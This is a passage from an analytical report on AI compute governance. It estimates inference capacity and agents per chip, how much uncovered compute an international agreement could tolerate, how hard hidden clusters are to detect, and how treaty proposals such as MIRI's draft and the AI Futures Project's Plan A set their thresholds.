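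The number of users a server can handle also depends on how much memory is left after loading the weights. The model stores intermediate results for every token in a session, called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. In this example, about 90 GB is left for the cache. Short chats need little memory, but if a long coding session needs 7 GB, the server can hold only 12 such sessions. SemiAnalysis notes that operators therefore move some of the cache to slower memory or disks, and that they have to do so efficiently.

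Prefill therefore depends mostly on arithmetic speed and decode on memory bandwidth, while the number of long sessions a system can handle at once depends mostly on memory size. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that the balance of these demands differs substantially between chatbots and agents that operate a computer. It also varies with the model's design and how much the operator has compressed the model, so the best hardware for one service may be a poor choice for another.

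### Why separate sites add up

Copies of a model at different sites don't need a fast link between them, because each one serves its own users. Requests and answers are mostly text, which an ordinary internet connection can carry. Links within a site matter more, since each copy is split across several chips and long sessions may require moving the KV cache between machines.

A holdout with twenty sites of 5,000 H100e can therefore serve about as many users as one with a single campus of 100,000 H100e. Serving users from separate sites doesn't require the averaging that might lose progress if the sites trained one model together. For inference, as for generating attempts in reinforcement learning, total uncovered capacity is a better measure than the size of the largest campus. The total should exclude only sites too small to hold the model.

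Adding up H100e gives a misleading total because an H200 and an H100 each count as one, although the H200 has about three-quarters more memory and 40% more bandwidth. A simple alternative is to add up memory bandwidth. Epoch AI does this for chips worldwide by multiplying each quarter's shipments of each type of chip by that chip's bandwidth. The main difficulty is that Nvidia's financial reports combine the H100 and H200, so Epoch has to estimate when buyers switched from one to the other.

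Which of two Chinese campuses is larger depends on whether they are measured by arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. Huawei's Horinger campus has the arithmetic speed of 81,000 H100s and Alibaba's Zhangbei campus has that of 32,000, which on paper makes Horinger about two and a half times as large for training. But Zhangbei's H20 chips each have only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed and slightly more memory bandwidth. If the whole site uses H20s, it has about 215,000 of them, with the combined bandwidth of 255,000 H100s. That is about two and a half times the bandwidth of Horinger's Ascend 910Cs, which together match roughly 100,000 H100s.

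### Epoch AI's inference index

Bandwidth alone is also an incomplete measure because it ignores prefill and the links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Epoch AI built the index because inference performance can improve much more from one chip to another than FLOP/s does.

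The index can be combined with chip sales to estimate total capacity. In outline:

inference capacity = number of chips of each type × inference performance of that type, added over all types

By this method, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold, so the average unit of compute became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

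This makes a holdout with old chips look less important. If it had 1% of the world's capacity on both measures and bought nothing for a year, its share would fall to 0.38% by compute and 0.22% by agentic inference. As with training, though, the holdout could still do everything it did before.

Demand may also reduce how much of this capacity is available. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If so, operators in a holdout could have paying customers for nearly all their chips, although a government could still take some of the chips for its own use.

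### China's chips for training and for inference

In one forecast, the chips China acquires in 2026 are equivalent to about 320,000 B300s for training, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000, and about 670,000 B300s for inference. The B300 is the processor in Nvidia's GB300 systems.

On these figures, another holdout that acquired 500,000 actual B300s in the same year would have added more training capacity than China but less inference capacity. A coalition that ranked the two by training capacity alone would underestimate China's capacity to run models.

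The difference comes partly from the mix of chips. In the forecast, about 60% of China's new compute is legally imported H200s and about 25% is domestically made Ascends. An H200 has about 40% of a B300's speed in 16-bit arithmetic but 60% of its memory bandwidth, so its performance is closer to a B300's in decode than in training.

Ascends also come closer to Nvidia's chips in inference than in training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one B300 can do the work of three to five Ascends in inference, and eight to ten in training. They started from a test in which a rack of 72 GB300 chips handled about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. They estimated that 16,000 Ascends could realistically handle 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day, or about 190 to 300 million per chip. The test favoured Nvidia in several ways, including shorter prompts and software tuned for its chips, so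 the true gap may be smaller.

China may be using only a small part of this capacity. ChinaTalk worked backwards from demand and estimated that Chinese inference and training together required at least 558,000 H100e. About 128,000 of these were for training, which leaves 430,000, or roughly three-quarters, for inference. It then estimated China's total stock at 2.8 million H100e by assuming that only 20% of the fleet is in use and the rest is in reserve, in transit or otherwise idle. The 20% figure is based partly on conversations, but if it is roughly right, China could run far more copies than it does now without buying more chips.

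### How many agents could 10,000 H100e run?

AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, measures how many agents a hardware system can support at once without becoming too slow, by replaying real coding sessions on it. An agent here means one session of a model that works through a task with tools, such as a code editor.

In the worked example, a developer in a holdout runs the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists it at 1.6 trillion parameters and gives results for a 4-bit version, whose weights are about 0.8 TB. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that GB300 chips supported 57.5 agents each in the benchmark, and H200s supported 1.4.

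The calculation is:

simultaneous agents = uncovered H100e ÷ H100e per chip × agents per chip

It assumes that all the chips are the same type, that all of them are running, and that the agents' work is similar to the coding sessions in the benchmark. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e and an H200 as 1.

| Hardware and model | Chips in 10,000 H100e | Agents per chip | Simultaneous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
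| H200, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10,000 | 1.4 | 14,000 |
| GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,000 | 57.5 | 230,000 |
| GB300, top closed models | 4,000 | About 1 to 5 | 4,000 to 20,000 |

The same 10,000 H100e can thus run either 14,000 or 230,000 agents, depending on the chips. Part of the difference comes from memory. In an eight-chip H200 server, the model's weights leave about 0.3 TB for the agents' sessions. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20 TB in total and can spread one copy of the weights across many chips, leaving much more room for sessions. NVIDIA attributes some of the gain to the fast links that join all 72 chips.

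These results show that the B300-equivalents used above can mislead when comparing holdouts' capacity to run models. An H200 has 40% of a GB300's arithmetic speed, but in this test it supports only a fortieth as many agents. A country whose stock is mostly H200s would therefore rank much lower for running large agents than for training. The forecast for China implies the opposite, perhaps because it gives more weight to memory bandwidth than to the links between chips. Either ranking could be right for some workload, so a coalition has to specify which kind of inference it is concerned about.

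The number also depends on how fast the agents have to work. Forkast describes targets from 20 tokens per second, with a wait of up to 10 seconds for the first token, to 180 tokens per second, with a wait of up to 3 seconds. At the slowest target, it reports that GB300s support 91,507 agents per megawatt. At about 1,250 H100e per megawatt, the example's hardware uses 8 MW, which would support about 730,000 agents. That is three times the figure in the table, possibly because the two results are for different speeds.

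The last row of the table would apply if the holdout trained or stole a model comparable to the best closed ones. It comes from *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), which estimates how many agents the world's chips could run. The paper starts with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, since this memory limits chip production, and calculates how many GB300-equivalents they would allow. That hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only about 33 million to 167 million with today's most capable models, which is 11 to 57 times fewer.

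Li and Bye also convert agents into working hours. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so 230,000 of them would work as many hours as about 970,000 full-time employees. The comparison doesn't account for the quality of the work, which varies, or for speed, though agents can work much faster than people. Uneven demand would leave some capacity unused. If the chips were busy 55% of the time, as ChinaTalk assumes for Chinese inference, about 127,000 agents would be working on average.

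A 10^26 FLOP training run would take ten months on 10,000 H100e. An amount of compute outside the coalition that seems small for pre-training could still let someone run a very large number of AI agents.

### Harms that need one copy and harms that need many

Some harms require running only one copy of a model. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 built Firefox exploits, which were webpages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. Each exploit cost about $1,000, so at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, it would take at most 330 to 670 chip-hours, less than one chip provides in a month. A single eight-chip server could do that in two to four days.

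An attacker who has such a webpage can use it against many people without running the model again. Advice on making a weapon is similar, because a group needs only one good set of instructions. Once someone has a capable model, a limit on uncovered compute does almost nothing to prevent these harms. The test is limited evidence, though, because the researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome and Firefox's defenders weren't trying to stop the attack.

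Other harms grow with the number of copies running. A fraud scheme that holds long, personal conversations with a million victims needs many sessions at once, as does a government that wants a model to read everyone's messages. A developer that wants to replace a large research staff with agents also needs many copies, plus compute for the agents' experiments. The difference between 14,000 agents and 230,000 matters a lot for these harms.

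Running many copies can also make up for a model's unreliability. If each attempt to break into a network succeeds one time in 20, sixty independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. At a day per attempt, one copy would need two months to make them all, while sixty copies could finish in a day. That speed matters when the opportunity is short, as with the attacks on Firefox, which would stop working against anyone who installed the security update.

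It is less clear that a very large number of agents could do things that a few could not. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that agents working in parallel will dramatically increase AI capabilities. If Naam is right, extra copies mostly do more of the same work. That would still be enough for mass fraud or surveillance, but a coalition worried about new scientific or military capabilities would have less reason to count agents.

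### What a provider can see

A company that rents out chips usually can't see whether a customer is training a model or running one, though network traffic might offer a clue. Chips on a large training run exchange data at regular intervals, whereas copies of a model serving different users exchange little. But a cluster generating attempts for reinforcement learning would be hard to tell from an ordinary chatbot service, because it is also running a model.

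A company that runs the model itself and sells access to it can see much more than one that only rents out chips, because it normally handles the prompts and answers. It can check these for signs of fraud or hacking, within the limits of privacy law and its promises to customers. But someone who wants to avoid such checks can download an open-weight model and run it on rented chips.

A compute provider may know its customer without knowing who the users are. A start-up that rents 1,000 chips could be reselling access to thousands of people, some of them through other resellers. A provider required to screen its customers would identify the start-up, but would have to rely on the start-up to check everyone else.

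Thresholds based on total operations don't help much. In the example with 200 users, the server achieves only about 6% of its peak speed during decode, so a provider that estimates operations from chip-hours, assuming 40% utilisation, would overstate them about sevenfold. By that estimate, an ordinary chatbot company using 10,000 H100e would appear to pass 10^26 FLOP after ten months without training anything. An attacker with one server would always stay far below that threshold.

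Better reporting would include the kind of hardware and how the operator has configured it. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that existing monitoring largely ignores these details, even though the same chips can have very different capabilities in different configurations. Its example is Nvidia's Rubin CPX platform, which assigns prefill and decode to different chips. Each group of chips can then specialise, so the system makes better use of the arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth it already has. Sales records and satellite images don't reveal such a setup, so a coalition estimating what a holdout can run would have to assume that the holdout uses the best configuration available.

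## How large a gap an agreement can tolerate

A coalition is unlikely to eliminate uncovered compute, so it has to decide how much to accept based on the harm it wants to prevent. If a single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe wherever it was trained, every gap has to be too small to train one. If the danger is that a rival gets a capability before anyone has prepared for it, the coalition can accept a much larger gap, as long as anyone using the uncovered compute stays far enough behind.

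On the absolute view of harm, a gap is tolerable if

uncovered H100e × months before someone stops the run × 10^21 < FLOP needed for a dangerous model

If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP to train and the coalition needs a year to discover a run and stop it, the agreement can tolerate a developer having at most 8,300 H100-equivalents outside its coverage. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the coalition's own data centres.

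On the relative view, a gap is tolerable if

time until the holdout has the capability − time until the coalition has it > time the coalition needs to prepare

A coalition that gets a strong hacking model in 2028 and needs a year to repair its software can tolerate a holdout that gets a similar model in 2030. The coalition can also widen its lead by building more data centres.

The choice between these views depends on how much a head start helps. It helps a lot with software flaws, because defenders can fix them before attackers have the tools to find them. It probably helps less against an engineered virus, since people still have to make and distribute a vaccine after an AI has designed it. If the danger is an AI that its own developers can't control, a head start is useful only if the coalition uses it to learn how to control such systems. Two detailed proposals for dealing with that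 last danger differ widely on how large a gap is tolerable.

### MIRI's fixed limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, is mainly worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work on its governance team, drafted a treaty to postpone it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The US and China would lead the coalition, and its rules on compute would be strict:

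- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or 1,000 accelerator-months.
- Nobody may add more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training to an existing model.
- Developers must declare training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and get approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor or pause them.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

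People could keep using existing models, including those that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, but the limits would stop a lot of current work. For example, Cursor used an estimated 330 times the compute allowed by the post-training limit when it trained Kimi K2.5 further to make Composer 2.5.

The treaty leaves almost no room for holdouts. Scher and colleagues think that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China paused together without enforcing the rules elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. On the absolute view, those lags only postpone the danger. The coalition would therefore deny holdouts AI chips and the machines for making them, and would sanction any that tried to build superintelligence. If sanctions failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt the project.

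### Why the limit is 10^24 FLOP

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits training compute. The team would prefer to limit dangerous capabilities directly, but developers can measure a model's capabilities only after training it, and by then the model may be impossible to contain. They can calculate training compute before they start, and inspectors can check it by monitoring the chips.

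Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or even an AI that could do AI research by itself. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's pre-training loss falls as compute grows, but they would still have to work out what a given loss means for the model's real-world abilities. Those predictions also assume that training methods and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

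MIRI concludes that the limit should be cautious, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the sensible thing is to brake hard. It didn't think the leading models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense, but thought they might be close. It therefore set the limit below the compute used to train some models near the frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

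The limit also allows for the one or two years that MIRI imagined would pass before the treaty took effect. During that time, better methods would keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP will do as much in two years as 9 × 10^24 does today. If it falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, 10^24 FLOP will do as much in two years as 10^26 does today, more than most of the 2026 Claude models took. A limit chosen to keep new models behind today's frontier might no longer do so by the time it took effect.

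MIRI says that negotiators should update the numbers. The treaty would also try to stop the compute requirement from falling further by banning research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would check that approved runs use only methods from before the ban. Scher and colleagues think the ban is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

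### Can anyone find 16 chips?

The 16-chip limit may be too low to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found in *How to Catch a GPU* that hidden hardware is hard to detect even in quantities well above 16 chips.

By one estimate, a site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 MW and usually has large cooling equipment that looks odd on a fairly small building. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100 H100e, everything fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside.

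Electricity records have the same weakness. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, so investigators could check them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, enough to run about 100 H100e, but millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount, so investigators would struggle to pick out the small data centres from electricity records alone.

These estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100e, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. A site with 10,000 could pass MIRI's 10^24 FLOP limit in three days and reach 10^26 in ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

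MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s is probably too small to monitor reliably, but calculates that such a cluster would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. A training run that long would be unprecedented and might give someone time to notice. MIRI also acknowledges that a higher limit would be easier to enforce, because 100,000 chips on a 10^26 FLOP run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 FLOP run, but it gave this consideration little weight.

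At the 40% utilisation used here, 16 chips would take more than five years to reach the main ban's limit. MIRI's shorter estimate is consistent with 50% utilisation in an 8-bit format, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs. At that faster pace, the same chips could pass the 10^23 FLOP post-training limit in 73 days and the 10^22 FLOP monitoring threshold in about a week, so the argument that they are too slow works only for the main ban. A developer with several such clusters might also pool them.

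Tracking new chips is more promising than searching for old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, however low the limit is, because so few companies make AI chips. Inspectors would then need to search mainly for chips made before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that about a million of the 20 million or so chips made so far may have no traceable owner. A coalition that wanted a very low limit would have to start tracking chips soon, before the number of untraceable chips grows.

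### Plan A and its covert project

The AI Futures Project, another US non-profit, accepts a much larger gap. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which the US and China agree to slow AI development. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Their estimates of the chance that something like it will happen range from 3% to 15%, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026).

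In the scenario, the two countries make their deal in 2029 and pause all new training while they locate the world's chips. Training resumes in 2030, with nearly all AI research public. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and developers hold it there while they learn to make it trustworthy. They start to build superintelligence only in 2040.

The plan doesn't depend on finding every chip. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e declare them first. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, about 2,800 H100e, has accounted for its holdings. About 1% of sales can't be traced to a final location, mostly because of smuggling and retired chips. Satellite searches find half of those chips, and the governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who hands over the rest. The remaining 0.5% would be about 1.4 million H100e by Hamamoto's figures.

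In the scenario, a covert project gets about 500,000 H100e. The world has roughly 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses about half for AI research and development. On the absolute view, this would be a disaster. At 40% utilisation, the project could pass MIRI's training limit in an hour and a half. In three months it could do 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than Nesov's earlier estimate for the largest models of 2026.

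The project could also be larger than the scenario assumes. The scenario's supplement on covert projects considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the deal, with both governments acting competently. It estimates that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100e, three times the scenario's figure, though it doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. Readers discuss the supplement's figures under a follow-up post, AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*.

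The figure of 500,000 H100e does not seem exaggerated, since Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is already higher. Many of those chips are presumably in private hands, and a government would have to collect them without anyone noticing to use them in a secret project.

### How slow a covert project would be

The case for tolerating such a project is that it would be very slow. The AI Futures Project expects the "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors, to take about a year if companies race. The group measures this from when AI can automate coding to when it could seize control. Its best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow the intelligence explosion by a factor of six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

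If each further tenfold cut has the same effect, the rule becomes

time needed = time at full compute × 6^(log10 of the compute ratio)

For instance, a project with a hundredth of the compute would take 6 × 6 = 36 times as long. The table applies this simplified rule to three sizes of covert project, assuming the explosion takes one year at full compute. The largest project has 1.4% of 200 million H100e. The ranges in brackets use the ends of the 80% interval.

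| Covert project | Time needed, if the one-year explosion uses 100 million H100e | Time needed, if it uses 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 62 years (18 to 120) | 18 years (7 to 28) |
| 1.5 million | 26 years (10 to 44) | 7.5 years (4 to 10) |
| 2.8 million | 16 years (7 to 25) | 4.6 years (3 to 6) |

The comparison depends heavily on how much compute the one-year estimate assumes. In the middle column, the explosion uses all the world's research compute. In a race, several companies would divide that compute, so the leader's share may be closer to the last column. However, world compute would keep growing during the race, which would make the covert project relatively smaller.

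The team's own result is closer to the middle column. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that a country hiding 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The coalition therefore has to make good use of its lead before the hidden project catches up.

This is a different kind of safety from MIRI's, because the covert project does eventually get a dangerous AI if nobody finds it. The team is betting that investigators will find it first, perhaps with new technology such as reliable lie detectors, or that the coalition will have trustworthy AI systems of its own by then.

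### What could shorten the lag

A covert project or a holdout might not lag by a reassuring ten years, because it doesn't have to develop everything itself. Under Plan A, nearly all research is public, so a secret project can use every new method as soon as it is published. The team accepts this and tries to make AI progress depend on building more hardware rather than on finding better methods, because a hidden project can't copy a data centre. In the scenario, the world has 60 billion H100e by 2034, so a covert project that still had 500,000 would have less than a thousandth of one percent of the total.

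One critic disputed that reasoning in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, arguing that researchers would probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic concluded that sharing research would be a mistake and that governments should restrict who may publish or even discuss it. The team replied that the plan does try to slow progress in methods. They were open to stricter rules if governments had the will, but worried that secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI systems are safe.

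Another reader objected that the covert project would be large in absolute terms. By one estimate, simulating a human brain takes a petaFLOP/s (10^15 operations a second), so 1.5 million H100e could in principle simulate more than a million brains, some faster than real time. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, and nobody knows how to write the software. But the objection applies to any plan that measures a hidden project only by its share of the world's compute.

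Stolen or copied models would shorten the lag further. A project that steals a finished model's weights catches up with that model immediately, and one that trains on its answers (distillation) saves much of the work. The scenario assumes that governments soon become confident they can prevent theft, and the team says governments should stay paused if they don't. The scenario also lists better ways to limit gains from distillation as an open problem. Without such protection, a holdout's lag could be as short as a few months, which is how far open-weight models now trail closed ones.

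The extra hardware that keeps a covert project far behind is also a risk. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls it "dry tinder" because governments could quickly redirect it to a race if the agreement broke down. The team suggests that a version of the plan could limit compute instead, which might also be easier to enforce. But the same covert project would then be larger relative to the legal ones. Under a complete halt to frontier training, even 100,000 H100e could let a covert project overtake everyone else. A coalition that slows itself down a lot therefore has more reason to take the absolute view.

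The biggest difference for a customer-screening coalition is that a holdout can openly buy chips and build large campuses. If a leading developer has 10% to 15% of the world's 35 million running H100e, the share OpenAI had of a smaller stock a year earlier, it has six to nine times as many as Malaysia's Nusajaya campus. By the AI Futures Project's rule, a developer with all of Nusajaya would progress four to five and a half times more slowly than the leader. But OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training. If the leader did the same, the developer with Nusajaya would progress only two to three times more slowly.

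The rule describes a future in which AI does most of the research, so it may not hold today. If it does, a coalition could perhaps tolerate Nusajaya on the relative view, depending on how quickly it could prepare. China would be much harder to tolerate because it has roughly a tenth of the world's compute, about as much as the leading American developer, although several competing companies split that compute.

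### Where rules and proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and find that four give a compute limit. The four are MIRI's proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The table lists them with existing rules and other schemes, on the assumption that speed limits refer to peak speed in a 16-bit format, so 10^17 FLOP/s is 100 H100e.

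| Rule or proposal | What it measures | Where the line is | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Total training FLOP | Extra duties above 10^25 | 10,000 accelerator-months |
| California's SB 53 | Total training FLOP | Extra duties above 10^26 | 100,000 accelerator-months |
| Egan and Heim | A customer's total FLOP | Screening from about GPT-4's training compute | About 26,000 accelerator-months |
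| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | Speed of hardware supplied to certain foreign companies | Licence from 12 million units of total processing performance | 760 H100e |
| MIRI | Total FLOP | Ban above 10^24, or 10^23 for post-training; monitoring from 10^22 | 1,000, 100 and 10 accelerator-months |
| MIRI | Chip count | Monitoring above 16 H100e | 16 H100e |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Total training FLOP | Ban above 10^25 | 10,000 accelerator-months |
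| Miotti and colleagues | Total FLOP and cluster speed | Ban above 10^27 or 10^19 FLOP/s; licence from 10^25 or 10^17 FLOP/s | Ban: 1 million accelerator-months or 10,000 H100e |
| Aguirre | Total FLOP and cluster speed | Ban above 10^27 or 10^20 FLOP/s; licence from 10^25 or 10^18 FLOP/s | Ban: 1 million accelerator-months or 100,000 H100e |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (rescinded) | National and company caps; share of a company's compute abroad | About 50,000 H100e for most countries; 7% of a large provider's compute in any one of them | See below |
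| Plan A | Share of world compute | Neither side hides more than about 1% | About 2 million H100e in 2029 |

The bans on total training compute set limits that differ by a factor of 1,000, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Some of that difference reflects different aims, but it also shows how little anyone knows about how much compute is dangerous. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow almost every known model, including Grok 4, while a limit of 10^24 would prohibit DeepSeek-R1.

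Proposals that limit both total compute and speed also have to set the two limits consistently with each other. At 40% utilisation, a cluster running at Aguirre's maximum speed would reach his total in ten months, while a cluster at Miotti and colleagues' maximum speed would take more than eight years. A ten-month training run is quite plausible, so under Aguirre's limits inspectors would still have to track how much compute each large cluster uses over time. Under the tighter speed limit, they could mostly rely on measuring the hardware, unless a developer pooled several clusters.

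The US AI Diffusion Framework capped the number of chips abroad as well as limiting shares. The Commerce Department issued the framework in January 2025 and announced in May that it would rescind it, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply. A group of close allies would have faced few limits. Most other countries could each have imported up to roughly 50,000 H100e between 2025 and 2027, not counting small orders and the chips of companies with special approval. A company with approval for a particular country could have installed up to about 320,000 H100e there by the end of 2027.

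Large cloud providers could get a broader approval, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in the US and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. Providers based in the US also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the US.

Such limits make sense for a country trying to keep a lead, but they do much less to stop anyone from training a particular model. A country with 50,000 H100e on one campus could complete a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, which is more compute than most of the 2026 Claude models took. The share limit was looser still, since a provider with 5 million H100e, about what Google owned at the end of 2025, could have put 350,000 in a single country. That is enough for two runs of Grok 4's size in three months.

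DeepSeek released R1 a week after the framework came out. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) describes how US policy swung from extreme confidence to self-doubt about staying ahead in AI. A country with 50,000 H100e could supply R1's estimated training compute in less than three days.

### Nuclear material and carbon dioxide

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long used an absolute limit. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also aims to detect a diversion within one month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it needs further enrichment.

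A coalition could define a significant quantity of compute in the same way. If it chose 10^26 FLOP, cutting the detection time from a year to a month would raise the tolerable gap, measured as compute held by one developer, from 8,300 to 100,000 H100e. Under MIRI's 10^24 FLOP limit, the gap would rise from 83 to 1,000 H100e. Faster detection would let a coalition accept a larger gap without accepting a more dangerous model, if it could also stop the run in time.

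The analogy has limits. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same, so the IAEA can keep the same threshold for decades. Chips are also reusable, so a developer whose run fails can start again the next day with the same hardware.

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the US declined to ratify, the 55% share could not be reached without Russia. The treaty came into force in 2005, three months after Russia ratified it.

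A carbon dioxide treaty can be judged by the share of emissions it covers, because a country with 1% of emissions causes about 1% of the warming. Covering most emissions therefore achieves most of the benefit. With AI chips, an uncovered 1% can be enough to produce a complete frontier model, so the absolute view gives no reason to measure coverage as a share. A share makes more sense on the relative view, because the share of chips outside the coalition helps indicate how far behind the holdouts will be.

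The coverage threshold would still have to be far higher than Kyoto's 55%. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the US, so the US could meet a 55% threshold by itself. If the same share applies to all the AI chips now running, an agreement covering only the US would leave out nearly 10 million H100 equivalents, enough for almost 300 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in three months.
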